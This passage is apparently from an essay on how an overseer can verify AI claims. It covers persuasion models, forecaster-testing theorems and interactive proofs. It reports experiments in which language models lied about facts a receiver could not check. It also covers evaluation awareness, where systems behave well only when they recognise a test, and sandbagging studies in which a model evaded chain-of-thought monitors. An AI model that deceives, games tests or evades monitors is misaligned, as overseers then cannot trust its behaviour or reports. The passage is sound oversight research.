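right. This is halfway between her unaided score and a perfect one, so the adviser can remove at most half of her mistakes. If she would get seven products in ten right by herself, its advice can raise that to 8.5 at most. Because she can always get at least half of them right from the prior alone, her score with advice is never more than 3/2 of her score without it.

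The proof is easiest to follow if every product has the same probability p of being good, and p is no more than 1/2:

1. For each product, add the human's point for a correct answer to the AI's point for the answer "good". If the product is bad, the total is always 1. If it is good, the total is at most 2. On average, then, the two of them share at most 1 + p points per product.
2. The AI could always draw a second, imaginary list of products from the prior and show the human both lists without telling her which is real. Each list is equally likely to be the real one, so any product that either list calls good has at least an even chance of being good. The human calls it good (the model settles ties in the AI's favour). This happens with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is at least 1.5p.
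3. The AI's best rule must earn it at least as much as this trick. That leaves the human with at most 1 + p − 1.5p = 1 − p/2 points per product. Without advice she would have scored 1 − p, so her error rate can fall from p to p/2 but no further.

She can get at most half, and she may get nothing. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the products are independent, the AI's best rule leaves her score unchanged. The AI can then treat each product as the prosecutor treated each defendant, mixing in as many bad products as it can while keeping her willing to call them all good.

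The overseer gains only when the products are related, because what the AI discloses to sell one product can also reveal something about another. In an example with six related bits, her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 1.26. The largest possible ratio is between 1.26 and 1.5, but its exact value is unknown.

An extraordinary claim that stands alone is a list with one item. If the overseer would accept it once she thought it as likely to be true as false, an adviser that only wants her to say yes will not improve her accuracy, even if it knows the answer and she knows exactly how it chooses its words. Real advisers are less predictable, so the results are better evidence of what incentives allow than of what any particular AI will do. They also cover only one adviser, and Yachbes and Tardos leave open how much a second one with different aims would help.

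### What AI systems claim when someone may check

The prosecutor and the adviser both follow rules that their audience knows. AI systems that write job applications or insurance claims are not bound by such rules and can make false statements. A reader can check some of their statements but rarely all.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) turns this situation into a game between language models. The sender is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which facts to state and what to say about each one, and it may lie. The receiver has two to eight checks, which it can make with tools on the stated facts, but only half of all the facts are checkable. It then estimates every fact. The sender is rewarded partly for accurate estimates and partly for inflated ones, and it loses the whole reward if a conclusive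 check contradicts anything it said.

A few checks can do much to deter lies about checkable facts, but they don't deter lies about facts the receiver can't check. If the receiver picks three of six checkable facts at random and every check is conclusive, it will catch a single lie half the time. The lie would then have to more than double the sender's reward to be worth telling.

The models mostly distorted uncheckable facts more than checkable ones, as this arithmetic implies. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far each sender's claims departed from the truth, weighted by how much each fact mattered. In the 12-fact version, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.20 on checkable facts and 0.38 on uncheckable ones. GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and 0.21, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.20 and 0.29. Gemini 3 Flash distorted the checkable facts slightly more, and GPT-4.1-mini scored zero on both. Kimi's heavy lying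 worked well with 12 facts but less well with 24, where receivers caught it more often.

Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok lied much more about both kinds of fact. When they let the receiver see the true value of every fact Grok chose to mention, Grok largely stopped lying but left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were best with full checking and worst with none.

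This comparison used only one pair, and the version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, which may explain part of the increase in lying. The instructions also told senders to be persuasive and maximise their payoff, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would deceive unprompted. It does suggest a statement is better evidence when the sender knew somebody might check it, even if nobody did. But an overseer who adds checks should expect the distortion to move to facts she can't check and facts the sender doesn't mention.

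### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A maker can also change a result openly and for good reasons. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

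In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage Astra's memory, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

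| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six settings, but this hardly affects the comparison between harnesses, because the gap is large at every setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

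OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

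OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its argument is sound. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and a poor score from a system that keeps losing its memory is weak evidence that it can't learn. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. It wants to compare models under the same conditions, and it believes that a future system with human-level general ability should be able to succeed under them.

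The 99.9% score is strong evidence that Astra, together with OpenAI's memory features, can learn nearly all of these games at least as efficiently as people do. On the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. But the score is almost no evidence about whether Astra could do this without those features, because its score on the adapter would have been the same either way. Astra does much less well under a simple, shared interface, where it scored 62.7%. That is also the right figure for comparing it with other models. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, so neither score establishes human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it does.

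OpenAI used the higher figure, 99.9%, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as evidence that the model had reached the top of the benchmark. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, but the mismatched figures make it look nearly thirteen times as high. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings is a fairer comparison for the 99.9%, although Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on a different set.

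## When a system can pass the test although the claim is false

Even if an overseer keeps a test away from the system's maker, the system can adapt its behaviour to pass. Economists and statisticians have studied a simple form of this problem, in which a self-proclaimed expert announces probabilities and a tester must decide whether the expert knows anything. Their results explain why some excellent forecasting records provide almost no evidence of knowledge.

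### A forecaster who knows nothing

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every day. His forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when he announces 30%, about 70% of the days when he announces 70%, and so on. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a person who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it, whatever the weather does, by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", before it was finally published in 1998.

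The forecaster needs randomness because an opponent could defeat any fixed rule. A "rainmaker" who controls the weather and knows the rule could send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin each day to choose between 45% and 55%, and the rainmaker has to settle the weather before the toss, it will rain equally often after each forecast in the long run. If half the days are wet, both forecasts are off by only 5 points. If more are wet, the forecaster can see this in the record and raise his forecasts.

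Hart's proof shows that some random strategy always works:

1. Treat the test as a game with a fixed number of days. Each day the rainmaker chooses rain or no rain, and the forecaster chooses one of ten forecasts: 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. Both remember everything that has happened, and both may choose at random.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. He could work out each day's probability of rain and announce the nearest of the ten forecasts. Rounding would put him out by at most 5 points, and over enough days luck would add at most another 5 on average. So he has a reply to every strategy that keeps his average error to 10 points.
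3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to finite games between two players with opposite interests. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to every random strategy of the rainmaker, he also has a single random strategy that is good enough against all of them.
4. He can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

The third step is surprising because this kind of reasoning is usually a fallacy. Hart notes that every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. He shows that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points.

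Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give a short proof. Let F(ζ, μ) be the probability of passing when the forecaster draws his theory at random from ζ and the true process is μ. Suppose a truthful expert passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth is. Then every μ has a good reply, which is to announce μ itself, and the minimax theorem gives

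max over ζ of (min over μ of F) = min over μ of (max over ζ of F) ≥ 1 − ε

apart from a loss that the forecaster can make as small as he likes. The left side is the probability of passing that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee himself.

A check's false-pass rate is the highest probability of passing that a system can achieve when its claim is false. If a test passes every truthful expert at least 95% of the time, its false-pass rate is also about 95%. If a forecaster knows the test and can find the right strategy, a pass then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.95, which is about 0.07 bits of evidence.

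### Where the theorem stops

The system that claims to predict a yes-or-no event correctly nine times in ten can't use this strategy. The theorem covers only tests that pass every truthful expert, including one who announces 50% every day because the event is a coin toss. An overseer who requires 45 correct predictions out of 50 would fail that expert, so the theorem doesn't cover her test. If the event is a coin toss, any forecaster has only a 1 in 475 million chance of passing, however he randomises.

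The trick works only if the set of possible truths is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The truths that fit the nine-in-ten claim don't form a convex set. If a coin toss decides whether the event has a 90% chance every day or a 10% chance every day, its chance on the first day is 50%, which a nine-in-ten forecaster could never announce.

Factoring a given number is a safe test for the same reason. The overseer doesn't have to pass a candidate that gives only its honest odds on the factors, so she can require the factors themselves, which are easy to check.

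The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for claims like "I know the probabilities". If an AI system gives a 20% chance of a recession and a 70% chance of a rate cut, a long record of good calibration does little by itself to show that it knows more than the overseer. Even for these claims, the danger may be smaller in practice, because the proof shows only that a strategy for passing the test without this knowledge exists, not that a system could feasibly compute it. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) mentions a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate.

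### Ways to expose a charlatan

Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if the tester picks a test at random from a set of such tests, a forecaster who knows only each test's chance of being picked can still pass with high probability.

Whether restricting the possible truths helps the tester depends on which truths are excluded. Suppose everyone knows that the event has the same probability q each day, independently of other days. The tester can then require the expert to announce q at the start, and an endless record would expose anyone who had guessed wrong. But suppose q was itself drawn at random, so that an expert might know only the odds on different values of q. Sandroni and Shmaya show that an ignorant forecaster can then pass any finite test again, even though the tester can estimate q as accurately as she likes. They construct a test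 that he can't manipulate, but it requires an infinitely long record.

Olszewski and Sandroni require the expert to give a whole theory before any data arrive, rather than only a forecast each day. The theory must state what he would forecast after every possible history, including those that will never happen. The tester makes an infinite list of sample histories that includes every possible beginning. Around each sample, she marks a set of similar histories, excluding the sample itself. She makes the sets small enough that, according to the expert's theory, the real history has at most a 1/2^k chance of falling in at least one of them. She does this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rejects the theory only if the real history falls in a marked set every time. A correct theory has zero probability of being rejected, because that probability is at most 1/2^k for every k. But for every random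 method an ignorant expert could use, there are histories on which he is certain to fail.

Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that this guarantee makes an ignorant expert likely to fail, and they don't confidently recommend the test. Such an expert can make his failure as unlikely as he likes if he can narrow the truth down to a finite list of processes, however long. An overseer could at least question an AI system about invented histories more easily than she could question a person, since she can run as many copies of the system as she needs.

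Even a complete theory may not be enough to show whether an expert is informed. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) let the expert state any opinion that satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms for rational belief. If a test rejects theories only after finitely many observations, and truthful experts are likely to pass it, then an ignorant expert can pass it too. The tester can catch him if she accepts only opinions that would, with enough data, come to agree with any compatible opinion.

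Comparing two experts is more practical. According to *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, a 2026 paper that summarises this literature, a tester can identify which of the two is better informed. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) also allows an undecided verdict. But if neither expert knows anything, both may still look good.

Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, therefore design a contract that an ignorant expert would refuse. It uses the Brier score, an accuracy measure that gives a forecaster the best expected result when he reports his true probabilities. Each expert receives the difference between his score and his rival's, plus a bonus b. If the true probabilities are f, his forecast is g and his rival's is h, his expected payment is

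‖f − h‖² − ‖f − g‖² + b

where ‖f − h‖² is the squared distance between two forecasts. An informed expert announces f and expects at least b. An ignorant one has to worry that his rival knows f, in which case he can expect only b − ‖f − g‖². Suppose he thinks the true chance of rain is either 10% or 90%. His safest forecast is 50%, at a squared distance of 0.32 from either, so he will refuse if b is less than 0.32 and he judges the offer by its worst case. The published formula would set b at 0.64, which is too generous, because he could then announce 50% and expect a profit even in the worst case. The method works once the bonus is smaller. It also needs a real rival, since two copies of the same AI would make identical forecasts and both collect the bonus.

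*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) treats expertise as the ability to find things out. Under its proposed contract, the expert receives a fee, names the outcome he considers least likely, and pays a fine if it happens. Suppose a clinical trial will succeed with a probability of 75% under one theory and 25% under another, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four. The fee is 45 pounds and the fine is 100 pounds. A charlatan who has no idea which theory is right will pay the fine half the time, so he expects to lose 5 pounds and refuses the contract. An expert who starts out equally unsure can use the pilot study to cut his risk of the fine to 3/8, so he expects to gain 7.50 pounds, less the cost of the study.

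A charlatan who is 90% sure of one theory would accept, because he thinks his risk is only 30%. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract experts would accept would also be accepted by charlatans who hold certain beliefs. With an AI system, the fine would presumably have to fall on its maker, who might be sincerely overconfident.

### Good behaviour under observation

Claims about a system's aims have a weakness similar to that of calibration records, because a system with bad aims can often behave well throughout a test.

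Suppose that a system with good aims never misbehaves, while one with bad aims is careful under observation and slips in an average of one trial in 1,000. The system with bad aims would have a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of completing 1,000 trials without a slip. A clean record therefore favors good aims by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7, or 1.4 bits. It would raise an overseer's confidence that the system has good aims from 50% to 73%, and she would need about 4,600 clean trials to reach 99%. If the system with bad aims never slipped under observation, no number of trials would distinguish it from the one with good aims.

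*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about a system's aims as indistinguishable under a test if they assign the same probabilities to everything the tester can observe. If a system can respond to signs that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests may be unable to distinguish good aims from good behaviour that depends on those signs. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model to comply perfectly when a prompt was explicitly marked as an evaluation and to behave differently in other contexts. Because the model was trained to do this, the experiment provides no evidence about how often such behaviour arises by accident.

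He also stresses that behavioural tests remain informative because they can find failures and rule out systems that misbehave even under observation. His definition of evaluation awareness is very broad, covering any statistical link between the test and a signal that affects behaviour. To pass thousands of trials, a badly motivated system would need a signal that almost never failed, or would have to behave well whenever it was in doubt.

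### How often systems recognise a test

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in several ways, with widely differing results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. One measure was how often a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where chance is 50%. The four open-source models scored between 78% and 81%, and the frontier models were also well above chance. But a model that can spot a test when asked to look for one won't necessarily do so in the middle of a task.

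Other researchers look for remarks about testing in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used very different tasks and found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates. The results depend so much on the model and the scenario that no single figure describes how aware AI systems are.

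A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore notes that rates of test awareness based on what models say may be unreliable. Anthropic found signs of awareness in the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 29% of audit scenarios, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

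Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI found that an experimental model, after reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, reasoned about grading so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test. Such reasoning can also lower a model's score, for example if the model correctly concludes that it is in an alignment test but wrongly assumes that the graders reward obedience to dangerous instructions.

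Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is also mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but only modest effects on its behaviour.

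The next table shows how much evidence the overseer could lose when a system recognises tests. It assumes that a badly motivated system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves once in 100 trials when it doesn't.

| Share of tests that the system recognises | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 clean trials | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,000 | 14.5 bits |
| 29% | 1,200 | 10.3 bits |
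| 41% | 370 | 8.5 bits |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 bits |
| 99% | 1.1 | 0.1 bits |
| All | 1 | 0 bits |

A system that recognised 41% of its tests would leave the overseer with more than half of the evidence. Clean trials become worthless only if the system recognises close to 100% of its tests. But the measured recognition rates may be too low, and the overseer can't tell by how much.

OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. If Astra still behaved as Sol had, it would pass 20 trials in a row only about one time in 480,000, so even 20 clean trials would practically rule that out. But they would do little to rule out the possibility that Astra recognised the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an online critique, raises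 this objection to OpenAI's "honeypot" test, in which Astra never took a forbidden shortcut that the researchers had planted. Astra's chain of thought discussed how it would be graded in about half of the instances. This doesn't prove that Astra behaved well because it expected to be graded, but it makes the clean record weaker evidence about real use.

OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the launch, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

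### Failing on purpose

One success can establish that a system has an ability, but failures may be deliberate. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments. This showed that Astra could carry out such attacks in those environments, whatever its reasons. A run of failures would have been much harder to interpret, because Astra might have failed on purpose.

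Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that a capable system would deliberately fail every task in a series. Then seeing it fail them all can raise the odds that it lacks the skill by a factor of at most 50. If she started at even odds, she could become at most 98% sure, and a 2% chance of being wrong may be far too high for a skill that could do great harm.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag evaluations without being caught, the model could evade monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra was following instructions, so these tests don't show that it would sandbag unprompted. But they do mean that a monitor's failure to notice sandbagging is weak evidence that a model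 was trying its best.

OpenAI also reported no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, considers the claim of inability unjustified. The criticism has merit, because successful concealment would also have left OpenAI without evidence. The null result is evidence against hidden reasoning only to the extent that OpenAI's search would probably have found any.

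### Does mathematics rule out verification?

An overseer who can't rely on behaviour might ask for a mathematical proof that the system complies with a written policy. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan represents each case as such a string and proves that, for any sound formal theory and any large enough n, the theory can't prove a statement of the form

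"x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n"

If a theory could prove that a particular string x has no program shorter than n bits, a short program could search through the theory's proofs until it found a proof of this kind, and then print the string. The program would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to specify n. For large n, that is fewer than n bits, so x would have a shorter program than the theory had proved possible.

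The proof is correct, but its contradiction comes entirely from K(x) > n and not from the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove such statements once n passes some limit. A verifier needs to prove only that a case complies, not that it is complex, and compliance may be easy to prove. For example, if the policy is that the string must contain an even number of bits, a simple program can certify every compliant string, however complex. Hasan's corollary, that any fixed verifier must miss some complex compliant cases, therefore doesn't follow from his theorem and is false for this policy.

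Some policies, such as the requirement that a program run forever, have compliant cases that a fixed theory can't prove compliant. That limit follows from much older work by Gödel and Turing. A sound verifier may withhold approval from a compliant case, but it never certifies a case that breaks the policy. The result doesn't imply that an overseer can't verify a particular action, or that evidence of safety is generally weak.

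Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof to each case is good, but it wouldn't avoid the limit he describes, because some cases can't be proved within the theory. The more serious problem for an overseer is that a proof covers only the written policy, and nobody knows how to write "has good aims" as a formal policy.

### Evidence that can break the tie

Two systems that behave identically in a test may still differ internally. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model is in a test-like or a deployment-like context. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that such probes may respond to the format of a prompt rather than to this difference in context, so an overseer shouldn't rely on a probe alone.

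A stronger method is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Mythos Preview still showed misaligned behaviour less often than two earlier Claude models that had not been altered in this way.

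If a system still behaves well after an intervention meant to stop it recognising the test, the overseer has some evidence that its good behaviour didn't depend on that recognition. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the intervention removed the recognition. If behaviour gets worse, the cause may be the loss of recognition or other damage from the intervention, so she would want to compare the result with the effects of similarly strong interventions on unrelated features.

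The alternative is to put the system in situations that it can't tell from real use, so that it can't save its good behaviour for the tests. Some existing tests are far from this standard. On a subset of the benchmarks in *EvalDetectBench*, three frontier models gave an average probability of more than 83% that a transcript came from an evaluation. But they disagreed about most transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, where GPT-5.4 was swayed more often by the realism of the task than by signs of testing.

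OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If a system misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of that size would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one instance. A clean record would therefore be informative, provided that the system took the simulation for real work and the monitor caught any misbehaviour. But routine coding tasks seldom offer a chance to do serious harm, and a system might well become suspicious if a test suddenly presented one.

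## What the overseer gains by choosing the checks

Recognising a test doesn't help a system that can't do what the test requires. Suppose an overseer secretly chooses two 300-digit prime numbers, multiplies them, and asks an AI system for the factors of the product. She can check the answer with a single multiplication, and that check is valid no matter how many times the system tried, who built it, or what it is trying to make her believe.

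A correct answer proves that these are the factors, but it only supports the larger claim that the system has a fast way to factor numbers. The system couldn't have found the factors by luck, but it might have read the primes from the overseer's computer, or the program that chose them might have been so predictable that the system could guess them. If she puts the chance of some such flaw at one in 10,000, the answer can support the claim about the method with a likelihood ratio of at most 10,000. She could raise this limit by asking several people to choose numbers on different machines.

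Some research problems also have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. Epoch AI points out, though, that most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement. Even when the answer is a concrete object, automatic checks sometimes accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

### Interactive proofs

If no short answer would settle a claim, the overseer may still be able to test it with questions that the system can't predict. Suppose a system claims that it can tell a pair of identical twins apart in photographs. The overseer tosses a coin to decide which twin to photograph, then asks the system which twin is in the picture. If the claim is false, the system has a 50% chance of being right, whatever it has worked out about her or the test.

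She then repeats the test with a new toss and a new photograph. A system that can't tell the twins apart will pass two rounds a quarter of the time and ten rounds one time in 1,024. If she initially put the chance that the system can tell them apart at one in a million, 20 correct answers in a row would bring her to about even odds, and 27 would take her above 99%, provided that nothing else in the photographs gives the answer away. Each round adds evidence because the toss is new and hidden from the system, so asking about the same photograph ten times would add nothing.

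Computer scientists call the general method an interactive proof. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues introduced it in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who asks random questions. The method has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability.
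- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability.

Soundness limits the false-pass rate against every strategy, including strategies that nobody has thought of. This is the protection that the calibration tests lacked.

Interaction greatly extends what a weak verifier can check. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation, credits Adi Shamir with proving in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who would win certain board games with perfect play, where a complete written proof could be far too long to read. The review also describes "arguments", a weaker version of interactive proofs in which soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

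Researchers have begun to train AI models to act as provers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes "self-proving models", which Noga Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024. Such a model answers a question and then proves to a fixed verifier that its answer is correct. The verifier is sound, meaning that it rarely accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question or prover. The model's ability to prove its correct answers holds only on average across the kinds of question it may face, so it may fail to prove some of them.

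Classical interactive proofs cover only computations that can be specified mathematically. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study tasks that also depend on human judgement or an outside database. For example, checking a long contract might require hundreds of judgements by a lawyer, whom the overseer wants to consult as seldom as possible. No interactive proof can keep the number of consultations low for every task, because the conclusion may depend on every judgement, and then the overseer would need the lawyer to check them all.

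Chen and colleagues show that a few random checks can be enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements would not change it. A false conclusion then requires many wrong judgements, and random checks will probably find one. If more than 5% of the judgements would have to be wrong, 90 random checks would miss all the wrong ones less than 1% of the time, whether the task involved a thousand judgements or a million. In the general version of their protocol, the AI has to send a checksum of its questions and answers at the start, which makes it hard to change them after learning which ones the overseer will check. But if a single bad clause can ruin a contract, the conclusion that the contract is sound isn't robust, and a few random checks would not be enough.

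### A protocol for people who make mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof is an algorithm that performs every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who gets tired and makes mistakes. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The human fixes the claim, the records it refers to, and the largest number of rounds she is willing to carry out.
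2. In each round, she chooses a check, the AI supplies the details she asks for, and she carries out the check.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she increases a running product that measures the evidence so far.
4. She accepts the claim as soon as the product reaches a threshold that she set in advance. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it.

The size of each increase depends on two numbers. The false-pass bound q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, whatever the AI does. Her reliability c is the lowest probability that she carries out a check correctly. A false claim is certain to fail whenever she does the check correctly and it exposes the error, which has a probability of at least c(1 − q). The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

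b = 1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst about her mistakes, which is that every check she bungles will pass.

The running product starts at 1, and she divides it by b after each pass. If she wants to accept a false claim with a probability of no more than δ, she sets the threshold at 1/δ, which is 100 for an error level of 1%. The proof that this works is short:

1. Suppose the claim is false and the product is now M. With a probability of at most b, the next check passes and the product rises to M/b. Otherwise it falls to zero.
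2. The expected value of the product after the next check is therefore at most b × M/b = M.
3. Since the product starts at 1 and never grows on average, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ to δ.

The proof doesn't assume that the AI is honest or that the rounds are independent. It holds even if the AI adapts every answer to what has happened so far, as long as q and c remain valid bounds.

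To limit the risk of rejecting a true claim, the human needs a third number, a, the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. A true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)^n.

### Two reviews at a 1% error level

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round she draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with her records.

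Suppose the list has 20 requirements and she never makes a mistake. A schedule with one conflict passes a random check 19 times in 20, so q is 0.95, and each pass multiplies the product by about 1.05. She needs 90 passes for the product to reach 100.

Drawing items at random is a poor way to check a list of 20 requirements, since the overseer could check every item once and be certain. Even if she got one check in ten wrong, going through the list twice would take 40 checks and keep the risk of missing a conflict to 1%, provided she was as reliable the second time. Random draws would take 101 checks to reach the same risk. For a list of 100 requirements, a 5% risk of missing a conflict and the same rate of mistakes, Zhang and colleagues calculate that she would need 332 random checks, far more than the 20 rounds they allow her.

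Random checks are much more useful if each one tests the whole claim. Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check in 1977 for the multiplication of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose an AI claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The overseer can test this as follows:

1. She makes a random list t of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column.
2. She multiplies B by t, and then multiplies A by the result.
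3. She multiplies C by t and compares the two answers. If AB = C, they must be the same.

If the claim is false, AB and C differ in at least one entry, say the one in row j and column k. Whatever the other entries of t are, at most one of the two possible values of its kth entry can make the two answers agree in row j. So a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one check takes about three million multiplications, while recalculating the whole product the ordinary way takes a billion. A check is only worth having if it takes less work than solving the problem, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) makes this a formal requirement.

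Suppose the overseer carries out 95% of these checks correctly and the AI answers adequately 99% of the time. Then b is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and a true claim passes each check with probability at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%.

| Checks passed | Running product | Guaranteed chance that a true claim gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 94% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 88% |
| 4 | 13 | 78% |
| 7 | 91 | 65% |
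| 8 | 173 | 61% |

The overseer accepts the claim after it passes eight checks. A false claim passes all eight less than 1% of the time, but a true one is only guaranteed to do so 61% of the time. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true one another chance to fail through somebody's mistake, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false. To guarantee that a true claim passes at least 90% of the time, she would have to carry out just over 99.5% of the checks correctly.

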